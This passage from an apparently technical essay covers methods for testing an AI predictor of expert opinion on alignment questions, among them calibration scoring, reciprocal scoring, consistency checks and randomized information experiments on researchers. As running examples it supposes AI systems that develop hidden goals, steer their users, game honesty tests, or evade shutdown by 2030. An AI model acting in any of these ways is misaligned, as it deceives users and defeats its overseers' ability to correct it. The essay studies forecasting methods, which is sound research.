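| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 54 | 54% |

A perfectly calibrated predictor's points would lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Here the two points on the left are ten percentage points above the diagonal and the two on the right are ten below it, so the predictor was overconfident. If every point were below the diagonal, the predictor would instead be overestimating how often panels agree.

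The Brier score of these forecasts is 0.226. Write f for a group's forecast and s for the share of its statements that came true, and average over all 100 forecasts. The score then splits into three parts:

Calibration error: average of (f − s)² = 0.0080
Resolution: average of (s − 0.54)² = 0.0304
Uncertainty: 0.54 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.2484
Brier score: 0.0080 − 0.0304 + 0.2484 = 0.2260

Calibration error should be low, and the team can reduce it by adjusting later forecasts, such as by replacing 0.9 with 0.8. Resolution should be high, because it measures how well the predictor separates statements that come true from those that don't. Relabelling the probabilities can't increase it. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, which is why Brier scores from different surveys are hard to compare. If 90% of the statements in another survey came true, a predictor that always answered 0.9 would score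 0.09.

With only 100 forecasts, chance has a large effect on the first two parts. A perfectly calibrated predictor that made the same forecasts would, on average, have a calibration error of 0.0085, slightly more than the 0.0080 here. A more specific test does show a problem. In the 80 forecasts that weren't 0.5, the side the predictor favoured should have won 62 times but won only 54. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. The team should choose this test before it sees the results. The resolution looks real, since random forecasts in five groups of this kind would have an average resolution of only about 0.010.

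According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Those have to be separate questions. If the predictor forecasts "at least half", "at least 65%" and "at least 80%" for the same question, one surprising panel can make all three wrong, so the team should plot them separately or use only one.

### From events to opinions

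AI systems now forecast events about as well as the best people. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on another set of events. Yet on TASTE, the best of nineteen models picked a researcher's preferred proposal only 60% of the time.

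The comparison is loose, because the systems, the scores and the amount of available information all differed, but it does show that skill at forecasting events doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting researchers' preferences. Calibration could still carry over, because a model that knows little about those preferences can be perfectly calibrated by staying close to 50%. TASTE's accuracy figures don't show whether the models did this.

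Event questions also come with information that conceptual questions lack, such as past frequencies, daily news and sometimes a market price. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A model could therefore do well on such questions largely by copying the price in the right cases. It could not do this on a conceptual question such as whether a question-answering AI would develop goals of its own, because nobody trades on it.

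Training a model on resolved events can also improve its calibration on unrelated benchmarks, but those benchmarks have known answers too. A team can test whether calibration on events carries over to predictions of expert verdicts. It uses event questions to work out how much to adjust the predictor's probabilities, applies the same adjustment to forecasts of a held-out survey, and checks whether the calibration error falls. If the error rises, the predictor's record on events is a poor guide to its calibration on expert verdicts. The team can't run this test on forecasts of the correct answers to conceptual questions, because it has no outcomes to compare them with.

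### Which questions get settled

News that a question has been settled can itself be evidence about the answer. In *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, William Gasarch reported a 2019 poll on P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Of 124 respondents, 88% thought the answer is no, meaning that P and NP differ. Gasarch asked this group to imagine that three eminent theorists told them someone had resolved the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 who replied, 17 would switch to thinking that P equals NP.

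Switching is reasonable because one clever algorithm could show that P equals NP, while a proof that they differ seemed very far away. Gasarch would have switched and was surprised that so few people did.

The same effect can make well-calibrated experts look overconfident. Suppose theorists give each of 100 open conjectures an 80% chance of being true, and 80 of them are true. Over the next ten years, researchers prove 4 of the true ones and refute 8 of the false ones, because finding a counterexample is often easier than finding a proof:

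All conjectures: 80 of 100 true = 80%
Settled conjectures: 4 of 12 true ≈ 33%

Anyone who looked only at the settled conjectures would conclude that the theorists' 80% was far too high. If proofs were easier to find than counterexamples, the theorists would look underconfident instead.

Alignment questions may be much easier to settle when the worried experts are right than when they are wrong. Suppose experts disagree about whether a certain training method gives models hidden goals. Catching one model pursuing such a goal would settle the question, but no number of uneventful deployments would rule out hidden goals. Settled alignment questions will therefore tend to be those on which the worried experts were right, and a team that used them for calibration would trust the field's warnings too much.

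The team can avoid this problem when forecasting opinion, because it decides which questions to put to the panel. If it draws them at random from its full list, the answered questions will resemble the unanswered ones. It can't do the same when forecasting the truth, because it can't choose which questions get settled.

### Right about the experts, wrong about the world

Researchers can score a predictor on a settled question against both what experts believed and what was true. Mathematics has the clearest cases, although its open problems are not conceptual questions.

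One case concerns nondeterministic logspace, a class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to make lucky guesses. An example is finding out whether a network contains a route from one point to another. Theorists wondered whether the class was "closed under complement", which would mean that such a computer could also confirm that no route exists. *Guessing the Truth*, a post from Richard Lipton's blog, recalls that most of them believed it was not. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi then proved that it is, by finding a way to count the points that can be reached. A predictor in 1986 might have made these forecasts:

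| Statement | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most theorists believe the class is not closed under complement | 0.95 | True | 0.0025 |
| The class is not closed under complement | 0.95 | False | 0.9025 |

The predictor was nearly perfect on the first statement and about as wrong as possible on the second. Anyone who treated the first forecast as the probability that the second statement was true would have made the same mistake as the theorists.

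Two famous problems settled in October 2026 are harder to use this way, because nobody had properly recorded what experts thought about them. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted, was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any exponential in n. The result also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, which says that no algorithm for the general problem is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

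Gasarch's poll did not ask about either hypothesis. One respondent, Paul Beame, suggested including them because much research now depended on SETH. He thought it plausible that SETH was false even if P and NP differ. Gasarch offered to ask about them next time if someone reminded him.

Other evidence suggests majority support, at least for SETH. Peterman, in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, interviewed Ryan Williams before the refutation and described his disbelief in SETH as a minority opinion. Williams explained that SETH was convenient to believe because it implied that many textbook algorithms were the best possible. But he also said that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose it, had deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture. Williams's disbelief was partly a working method, since trying to refute SETH was a good source of ideas. Even a sincere answer to "do you believe this?"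 may therefore reflect how someone works more than the odds they would accept, so a survey should ask for probabilities.

Publications would have been an even worse guide. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports Daniel Lokshtanov saying that the refutation could affect about 50 of his papers. Counting each of them as a vote for the hypothesis would confuse assuming it with believing it. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Impagliazzo, was surprised, and that Williams felt vindicated. A survey taken after the refutation could not reliably recover the earlier balance of opinion, because people tend to remember having been less wrong than they were.

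Theorists were divided about the *Unique Games Conjecture* before OpenAI's model proved it. The conjecture implies that, even when 99% of a set of simple equations can be satisfied at once, finding values that satisfy just 1% is intractable unless P equals NP. Boaz Barak saw no consensus on it in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012), and neither did Aaronson in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* (2014). Barak had believed the conjecture false, but after a series of papers proved a weaker version in 2018, he considered it most likely true, according to *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reported a wider shift in the same direction. But *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (January 2020) described both Unique Games and the two time hypotheses as having become less clear.

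The right forecast of opinion therefore depended on the year, even though the truth did not. A predictor that forecast an even split in 2012 and a majority in favour in 2018 would probably have been right both times. It also reflects well on the experts that they changed their views in response to partial evidence, eight years before the proof.

Public forecasts often combine whether a claim is true with when it will be proved, so they don't show how likely forecasters think the claim is to be true. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 19 people was 30% for the question *Will the Unique Games Conjecture be proved by 2030?* Someone who was 90% sure of the conjecture could give that answer if they thought a true conjecture had a one-in-three chance of being proved in time. Someone who was only 50% sure could give the same answer if they expected faster progress.

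None of these cases shows how often experts are wrong. In *NP is Hard* (2018), Lance Fortnow complained that people cherry-pick surprises and ignore the vast majority of theorems that went the way everyone expected. He saw no major surprises in complexity theory since the early 1990s. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) gives the four-colour theorem as an example of a correct guess. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis predicted a result about the limits of quantum computers, which an AI-generated proof confirmed in November 2026.

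To measure experts' accuracy, a team needs a list of questions put to experts before anyone knew which ones would be settled. Gasarch's poll provides such a list, and it also shows how much the choice of panel matters. It asked whether a fast algorithm can always tell if two networks have the same structure. Of the experts, 70% said yes, compared with 40% of the other respondents, so one group's majority will have been wrong whichever way the question is settled.

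Settled questions also test whether a predictor can tell opinion from truth, as Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI to do. The most informative questions are those the experts got wrong, but a model trained on data from after the answer came out will already have the answer from its training. An easier source of test questions is a project like Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which collects probabilities for the same events from experts, a forecasting community and AI systems. A team could have its predictor forecast both the experts' median and the event. If the two forecasts are nearly always the same, the predictor is probably using its estimate of expert opinion to forecast the event, or its own view of the event to estimate expert opinion.

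### Paying forecasters to predict one another

When nobody will learn the answer to a question, organisers can't reward forecasters for getting it right. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding them for predicting one another's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to match its answer is to research it carefully too.

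Karger and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of the method. Everyone could submit a lazy guess, and the guesses would match. Friends in different groups could agree on an answer. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic has a reason to report an optimistic number. Someone with private information has a reason to ignore it, unless others are likely to find it as well. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But others are unlikely to find confidential results at AI companies, so a panel of alignment researchers might leave out some of its best evidence.

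In the first of two experiments, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about a month ahead. Karger and colleagues offered prizes to some for accuracy and to others for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a control group that winners would be drawn at random. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in units of that group's standard deviation, so lower is better:

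| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to predict the superforecasters' answers did about as well on the main measure as people who tried to predict the correct answers, and slightly worse on the second measure. This is good evidence for the method when organisers know whose answers participants should predict. The superforecasters had proved their accuracy on earlier questions, but alignment researchers have no comparable record on conceptual questions.

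The second experiment used questions that nobody could resolve. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, with no new policy and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

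The forecasts of deaths without new policies resolved, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the total had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring could not have detected this error, because everyone would have earned the full reward if both teams had settled on 280,000.

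Karger and colleagues' mathematical model explains why. In the model, each forecaster's information equals the truth plus an independent error that averages zero, so the errors cancel out and the groups meet at the truth. Now add the same error, b, to everyone's information:

Median of group 1 ≈ truth + b
Median of group 2 ≈ truth + b
Difference between the groups ≈ 0
Error of each group ≈ b

Larger groups bring the medians closer together but leave the groups' shared error, b, unchanged. Two groups of alignment researchers who rely on the same papers could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about existential risk, where shared errors are especially hard to rule out. Before relying on it for these questions, an organiser could at least build the groups from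 people with different assumptions, so that agreement between them would be stronger evidence of accuracy.

### Consistency checks

Some mistakes can be detected without an expert panel or a known answer. Cooper and colleagues test for them with ACCoRD, the consistency benchmark in their Conceptual Reasoning Index. In a typical test, a model gives the probability of A and, in a separate conversation, the probability of "A and B". The second probability should never be higher than the first, because "A and B" can't be true unless A is. ACCoRD has close to 14,000 model-written constraints of 18 types, some of them about preferences. The index uses only the 567 that people have checked.

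An inconsistent forecaster is certain to have made an avoidable error. Suppose a predictor gives 0.5 to A and 0.7 to "A and B". Changing both to 0.6 lowers the total squared error whatever the truth turns out to be:

| What is true | Error with 0.5 and 0.7 | Error with 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| A but not B | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Not A | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Passing such checks is much weaker evidence. A forecaster who gives both statements a probability of 0.6 is consistent, and so is one who gives both 0.01, but at least one of them must be badly wrong. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat inconsistency as a reason for distrust. A team would learn even less from checking a predictor like Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues want to train it by removing inconsistencies. It might then pass every check whether or not its probabilities were accurate.

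The predictor's probabilities for statements about the panel must also be consistent. For any question, "at least 65% will agree" can't be more likely than "at least half will agree". But the team shouldn't require the predicted verdicts to be consistent with each other, because experts' own answers sometimes aren't. The AI Impacts respondents who dated the automation of all tasks decades before that of all occupations gave answers that are hard to reconcile, and a predictor that had corrected this would have forecast them badly.

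Even specialists can contradict themselves on technical points. If P equals NP, then the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult classes of problems, collapses into a single class. Ten people in Gasarch's poll who thought P equals NP also answered the question about the hierarchy, and two of them said it does not collapse. This contradiction is not visible in the poll's totals, because about 12% of respondents thought P equals NP and 15% thought the hierarchy collapses, as one would expect from consistent people.

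### Consistent experts with an inconsistent majority

Totals can also look contradictory when every expert is consistent. Suppose a safety case for the developer's next model depends on two claims. A is that the honesty tests measure honesty and not just skill at passing tests, and B is that the next model will have the same tendencies as the present one. Three experts answer:

| | A | B | A and B |
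|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of experts can accept A, accept B and reject "A and B" without any expert making a mistake, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. A predictor that forecast all three majorities correctly would fail a consistency check on them. Training it to pass would teach it to forecast the wrong verdict on a safety case that requires both A and B.

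The team should therefore apply the checks to each expert's predicted answers, allowing for the contradictions real experts make. When it has forecast only the share of experts who accept each claim, it can use a weaker rule. If each expert is consistent, the share that accepts "A and B" can't be larger than the smaller of the two separate shares, or smaller than their sum minus 100%. If 40 of 60 researchers accept A and 40 accept B, anywhere from 20 to 40 could accept both, so a forecast of 45 would break the rule.

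Medians cause similar trouble when experts give probabilities. The probability of A should equal the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A but not B". Suppose one expert gives those two possibilities 0.6 and 0, another gives 0 and 0.6, and a third gives 0.1 and 0.1. Their probabilities for A are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The median is 0.1 for each part but 0.6 for A. Averages do add up, so the team can check them directly.

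The more claims a safety case needs, the less the majority vote on each claim indicates whether experts accept the whole case. If three experts each reject a different one of three claims, every claim gets two votes out of three, but no expert accepts the whole case. A team that wants a verdict on the whole case has to ask the panel about it in a separate question, on the same form as the individual claims, and have the predictor forecast how individual panelists will combine their answers.

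## Testing counterfactual forecasts with randomized information

A safety case relies on evidence that may later turn out to be wrong, so the team will want to know how much expert support depends on each piece of it. Suppose a paper reports that a question-answering AI began steering its users, although its developers never trained it on the effects of its answers. The team asks the predictor what researchers would say about the running example if this result had failed to replicate. This is a *counterfactual query*, a question about what experts would say if they had different information or if the world were different. No team could convene a panel for every such query, but good answers from the predictor would show which experiments are most worth repeating.

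An ordinary survey can't check counterfactual forecasts, because it records only what each researcher thinks given what they know now. Comparing people who have read a paper with people who haven't doesn't help much, since the readers probably already took the subject more seriously. Surveying the same people before and after they learn something is better, but still unreliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered a survey twice at an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Some of that rise may have come from thinking about the question a second time or from the mood in the room, and people who disliked the event may have left before the second survey. Without a similar group that didn't attend, nobody can tell how much of the 6.4-percentage-point rise came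 from what the audience heard.

### From a sealed forecast to a measured shift

An *information experiment* creates the missing group at random. Some respondents see a piece of information, which can be a paper, a result, an argument or even the predictor's own forecast, and the others don't. In the example, the team needs a real failed replication, because inventing one would mean deceiving the panel. Suppose a second laboratory has repeated the study, found no steering and not yet published. It lets the team show a one-page summary to part of the panel in confidence:

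1. The predictor reads the summary and the full plan of the experiment, then forecasts how far the summary will move the panel's average answer. The team seals the forecast.
2. Sixty researchers each give a probability, from 0 to 100%, that the AI in the running example would develop goals of its own. They also estimate the chance that the steering result would replicate.
3. A random draw sends the summary to 30 of them and a page of the same length on an unrelated subject to the other 30.
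4. All sixty answer both questions again.
5. The team calculates the average shift and opens the forecast.

Write Y(1) for the answer a researcher would give after reading the summary and Y(0) for the answer the same researcher would give without it. The *average treatment effect* is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole panel. Nobody can observe both answers from one person, but random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the difference between them estimates this average. The results might look like this:

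| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the replication summary | 58 | 49 | −9 |
| Read the unrelated page | 57 | 55 | −2 |

The estimated effect is −9 − (−2) = −7 points. The second group's answers fell by two points although it learned nothing relevant, so without that group, the estimated effect of the replication would have wrongly included those two points. A forecast of −12 would have overestimated the size of the effect by five points.

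An average can hide opinion shifts in opposite directions. Researchers who were sure that the steering result would hold up have a reason to change their minds when it doesn't, while those who never believed it have little reason to. The team can use the replication question in step 2 to separate these groups, then ask for a forecast for each. This tests whether the predictor can predict who will change their minds as well as by how much.

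### Choosing the text, the control and the date

Economists have used this method for years, mostly on the general public, and *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews what they have learned about the design. One problem is that any text on a subject makes people think about it, which can change their answers even if they learn nothing. An *active control* deals with this by giving the second group different information on the same subject, such as a report of another steering experiment that did replicate. Both groups would then think about steering, and only the content would differ. However, the forecast would have to be about the difference between the two texts' effects, and a ten-point difference could come entirely from one text. The unrelated page is the better control if the team wants to know the effect of learning about the failed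 replication compared with learning nothing.

Respondents may also give the answer they think the organisers want. Haaland and colleagues found that this mattered little in many online experiments, but alignment researchers will easily guess how a failed replication is supposed to change their opinions. To reduce this problem, some organisers have made a follow-up survey look like an independent study by sending it through a market research company, with a new consent form and unrelated questions at the start. That would be hard in alignment, where people recognise one another's projects. The team can more easily put the key question among several others, word the summary neutrally and ask at the end what respondents thought the study was for.

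Delayed follow-ups are useful for another reason, because reactions to new information tend to fade. In the experiments that Haaland and colleagues review, a respondent's new estimate usually lies somewhere between the old one and the figure they have just read. The *learning rate* is the fraction of that distance the respondent moves, after allowing for changes in the control group:

| What people estimated | What they read | Learning rate at once | Learning rate later |
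|---|---|---|---|
| House price growth | Past house price growth | 0.18 | 0.13 after two months |
| Chance of a recession | A professional forecast | 0.32 | 0.13 after two weeks |
| Inflation | Official statistics or price changes | 0.3 to 0.8 | About half as much after two months |

A forecast of a shift therefore needs to specify when opinions will be measured. Researchers can give quite different answers right after reading the page and a month later, and a team planning a release probably cares more about the later ones. Waiting also creates problems, because some panelists won't reply again, and in the meantime the second laboratory may publish or a panelist may mention the result to a colleague in the other group.

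The forecast must also specify which opinion will change. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment that made people much more pessimistic about social mobility, raising their estimate of the chance of staying in the poorest fifth by 9.7 percentage points, but had essentially no average effect on the policies they supported. Researchers could likewise accept that the steering result was wrong and still expect question-answering systems to develop goals for other reasons. If the form asks about both the result and this expectation, the team can tell whether a small change in the expectation means that researchers distrusted the replication or that they thought it irrelevant.

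### How large a shift sixty researchers can reveal

Small panels are the main obstacle. If answers on the 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of:

25 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 6.5 points

A 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the significance threshold, plus 0.84 to raise the chance of exceeding it from 50% to 80%). With a standard error of 6.5 points, the smallest reliably detectable shift is about 18 points, and a single page will rarely move experts that far.

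Prior answers help a great deal. If they correlate with the final answers at 0.8, they account for 0.8² = 64% of the variance. Adjusting for them leaves 36%, which multiplies the standard error by √0.36 = 0.6:

Standard error: 6.5 × 0.6 ≈ 3.9 points
Smallest reliably detectable shift: 18 × 0.6 ≈ 11 points

That is still too large for many purposes. Detecting a shift of 6.4 points, as at the Harvard event, would take about 170 researchers even after adjusting for their prior answers. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 respondents per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 15% of a standard deviation without that adjustment. Two groups of that size would require more than ten times as many people as the alignment survey by Berg and colleagues.

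Detecting an effect is also easier than grading a forecast of its size. In the example, the 95% interval around the −7 runs from about −15 to +1, which includes both the predictor's −12 and the obvious baseline forecast of zero. One experiment with sixty researchers could be enough to identify a wildly wrong forecast, but not to distinguish a good forecast from a mediocre one.

In medicine, a crossover design gets more data from each patient by giving everyone both treatments in a random order, with a gap for the first to wear off. A gap wouldn't work here, because researchers who have read about the failed steering replication will still know about it afterward, but the team can use two topics instead. Group 1 reads about the replication and gets an unrelated page in place of a new interpretability result, while group 2 reads about the interpretability result and gets an unrelated page in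 place of the replication. Everyone is then in the treatment group for one topic and the control group for the other. The shift on each topic is as hard to measure as before, but the smallest detectable average of the two shifts falls from 11 points to about 8.

Extending this to twenty short texts, with a fresh random draw for each, gives twenty shifts from the same sixty people. The team can then ask whether the predictor exaggerates shifts in general. If its real error varied from text to text with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of its average error would be about 1.2 points. It can also check whether the predictor knows which texts move people most, although noise limits how well anyone could do. If the true shifts had a standard deviation of 5 points, a perfect forecast would correlate with the measured ones at only:

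√(5² / (5² + 3.9²)) ≈ 0.79

Twenty texts with two rounds of questions could easily take each researcher an hour and a half. The texts should also cover very different subjects, because people apply what they read about one subject to others. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues cite, information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth.

Pooling results from several panels also makes smaller shifts detectable. Four panels of sixty people reading the same text would halve the smallest detectable shift, to between 5 and 6 points, but each panel needs new people who haven't yet heard the news. Teams that share a standard design could instead pool results from different texts.

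Adding a model's predictions to an experiment can also make its estimates more precise. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when this happens and provide software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. The gain depends on how much variance the predictions explain beyond what the prior answers already explain. If a forecast of each panelist's final answer, made before the random draw, raised the explained variance from 64% to 70%, the smallest detectable shift would fall only from 11 points to 10.

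### Forecasting experiments on the public

The best-known test of whether language models can forecast such shifts is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. It used 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 played many different respondents in each version of each experiment, and the difference between the simulated groups was the forecast. Across 476 effects, the forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.85. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

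The version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that the models were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many treatments at once), but still about as high as those of pooled expert forecasters.

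GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which neither a correlation nor a ranking score penalises. A team could use such forecasts unadjusted to predict which finding would matter most to researchers, but not to predict whether support for a safety case would fall below half. For that, the team could shrink the forecasts by a factor estimated from earlier experiments, though those experiments would have to be on researchers.

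*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that simulated answers can look realistic even when the forecast shift is badly wrong. Suppose the real averages are 52 without a text and 56 with it, and a model's simulated averages are 50 and 58. Each simulated average is within two points of the real one, but the simulated shift is eight points and the real shift is four. Good scores on the held-out surveys described earlier are therefore weak evidence that a model's counterfactual forecasts are accurate.

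Models also produce significant effects that experiments with people did not find. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of 156 experiments in psychology and management in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people were significant in the simulation. This would be a serious fault in forecasts about alignment researchers if most short texts don't change the researchers' judgments.

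Accuracy also depends on the subject. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments with 78% accuracy, but experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were much harder to predict. Questions about what AI systems might want are probably closer to that group than to experiments on prices.

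Newer models are considerably better at forecasting effect sizes, at least in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of experiments whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and asked them to forecast the effects directly. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021 squared standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting zero gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035.

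The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Their 80% intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results for five of the six models, and 65% for the oldest, GPT-5.1. Effects with wider intervals were harder to predict. Leakage seems unlikely to explain the models' accuracy, because each model still beat the average-effect baseline after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that model had forecast best. Forecasts tended to be better when the experimental plan was longer, which is a good reason to give the predictor the whole design and not just the question.

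GPT-6 Astra's average absolute error was 0.098 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points on the panel's scale. If a predictor were that accurate about alignment researchers, the noise in an experiment with sixty of them would be larger than the predictor's error. The team can correct for this as Vivalt does, by subtracting the squared standard error of each measured effect from the squared error of the forecast. For the forecast of −12 and the measured shift of −7, the corrected squared error is 5² − 3.9² ≈ 10 instead of 25. The corrected value can be far off for a single experiment, so only the average over many experiments is informative.

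### From the public to AI researchers

Accuracy on these experiments may not carry over to experts. Most members of the public who read an argument about a policy are seeing it for the first time, while alignment researchers have often already debated the arguments they are shown. Researchers will also look for flaws in the method before accepting a result. And a model's training data contains far more about how ordinary people react to persuasion than about how a few hundred researchers react to a failed replication.

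The short passages in Field's survey were part of a small information experiment on AI experts. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about a technique for blocking malicious uses of AI, was the control. Concern about AI risk rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant effects. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the magazine article produced similar responses.

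The experiment was too small to show that experts don't respond to arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly spread. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the five-point scale. Even with an adjustment for prior answers that correlated at 0.8 with later ones, the smallest reliably detectable difference between two texts would have been about 0.6 points. That is larger than the 0.41-point gap between academics and industry on whether future AIs will be tools without goals. The 24 people who dropped out could also have distorted the comparison if some texts led more sceptics to quit than others.

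Field's texts were general arguments too, and some respondents dismissed them as dramatic storytelling or naive extrapolation. A specific new result might have more effect, since readers can't have considered it before. For now, "no shift" is a sensible baseline for any forecast about AI researchers. Because GPT-4 tends to exaggerate effects on the public, a predictor that regularly forecasts large shifts among experts should be accurate on several experiments before a team relies on it.

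### What a team cannot randomize

The question about the failed replication could mean what researchers would say if they learned today that the result was wrong, which is what the experiment measures, or what they would say if the result had failed from the start. In the second case, nobody would have built on the paper, some researchers would have chosen other projects, and they might now be worried about different problems. No summary can recreate that history, and the team should tell the predictor which meaning it intends.

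A team also can't randomize who experiences an event in the world, such as a serious AI accident, but it can randomize the dates on which it surveys people. If an accident happens during the survey period, chance will have decided who answered before it and who answered after. But the difference between the two groups still includes the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks, and the team has to wait for an event it can't schedule.

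A team also can't withhold what everyone already knows. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted, for example, a team that wanted to know what complexity theorists would believe without the refutation would struggle to find thirty who hadn't heard of it. Reminding experts of a known result tests only the effect of having it in mind. Students who haven't yet met a famous argument can take part in an experiment on it, but their reactions may be a poor guide to those of people who have worked with it for ten years.

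A team could partly test forecasts of how reflection would change experts' answers by paying a random half of the panel to spend two days on the question, then comparing their answers with those of the other half. Extending the result from two days of thought to the years of work that a field puts into a hard question would be guesswork, especially if nobody has thought of the decisive argument yet.

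### Asking experts what would change their minds

When an experiment can't test a question, a team can ask experts to forecast their own reactions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study of disagreement about AI risk, 22 sceptical and concerned participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. They also gave *conditional forecasts*, the probabilities they would assign to a catastrophe depending on how a crux turned out. The institute's *adversarial-collab* repository lists these forecasts by person and crux, along with each person's camp.

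Suppose an expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20%. The crux is whether an AI system will evade an attempt to shut it down by 2030, which the expert considers 25% likely. The expert's risk estimate would be 32% if this happened and 16% if it didn't:

0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 8% + 12% = 20%

The expert's numbers are consistent with each other. The expert expects to move by 12 points in one case and 4 in the other, which shows how much the crux matters. A predictor can forecast such answers, and researchers can then check those forecasts with an ordinary survey of the panel.

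Hypothetical questions have a weakness: people may not know how they would react. An expert who says "I would go to 32%" may find reasons to stay at 22% when the event happens, or may change the forecast by more than expected. Haaland and colleagues add that these questions can be mentally taxing and that respondents may put less effort into them. Respondents may also imagine changes that weren't in the question. For instance, someone who pictures an AI evading shutdown by 2030 will probably also picture faster progress in general.

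The institute could check some conditional forecasts by asking the same people again in 2030, but an information experiment is faster and takes almost no extra work. After the 30 researchers in the control group have given their final answers, the team asks what they would have said if they had learned that the steering result failed to replicate. It then compares their replies with the answers of the 30 who read the summary. If the control group predicts a drop of 15 points and the readers' answers drop by only 7, researchers overestimate how easily they change their minds. Repeating this on several topics would show how far to discount conditional forecasts about events that nobody can stage. The control group's guess is also a strong baseline for the predictor. If researchers can forecast their own reactions better than the predictor can, it has little to offer on these questions.

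## When a published forecast changes the experts' answers

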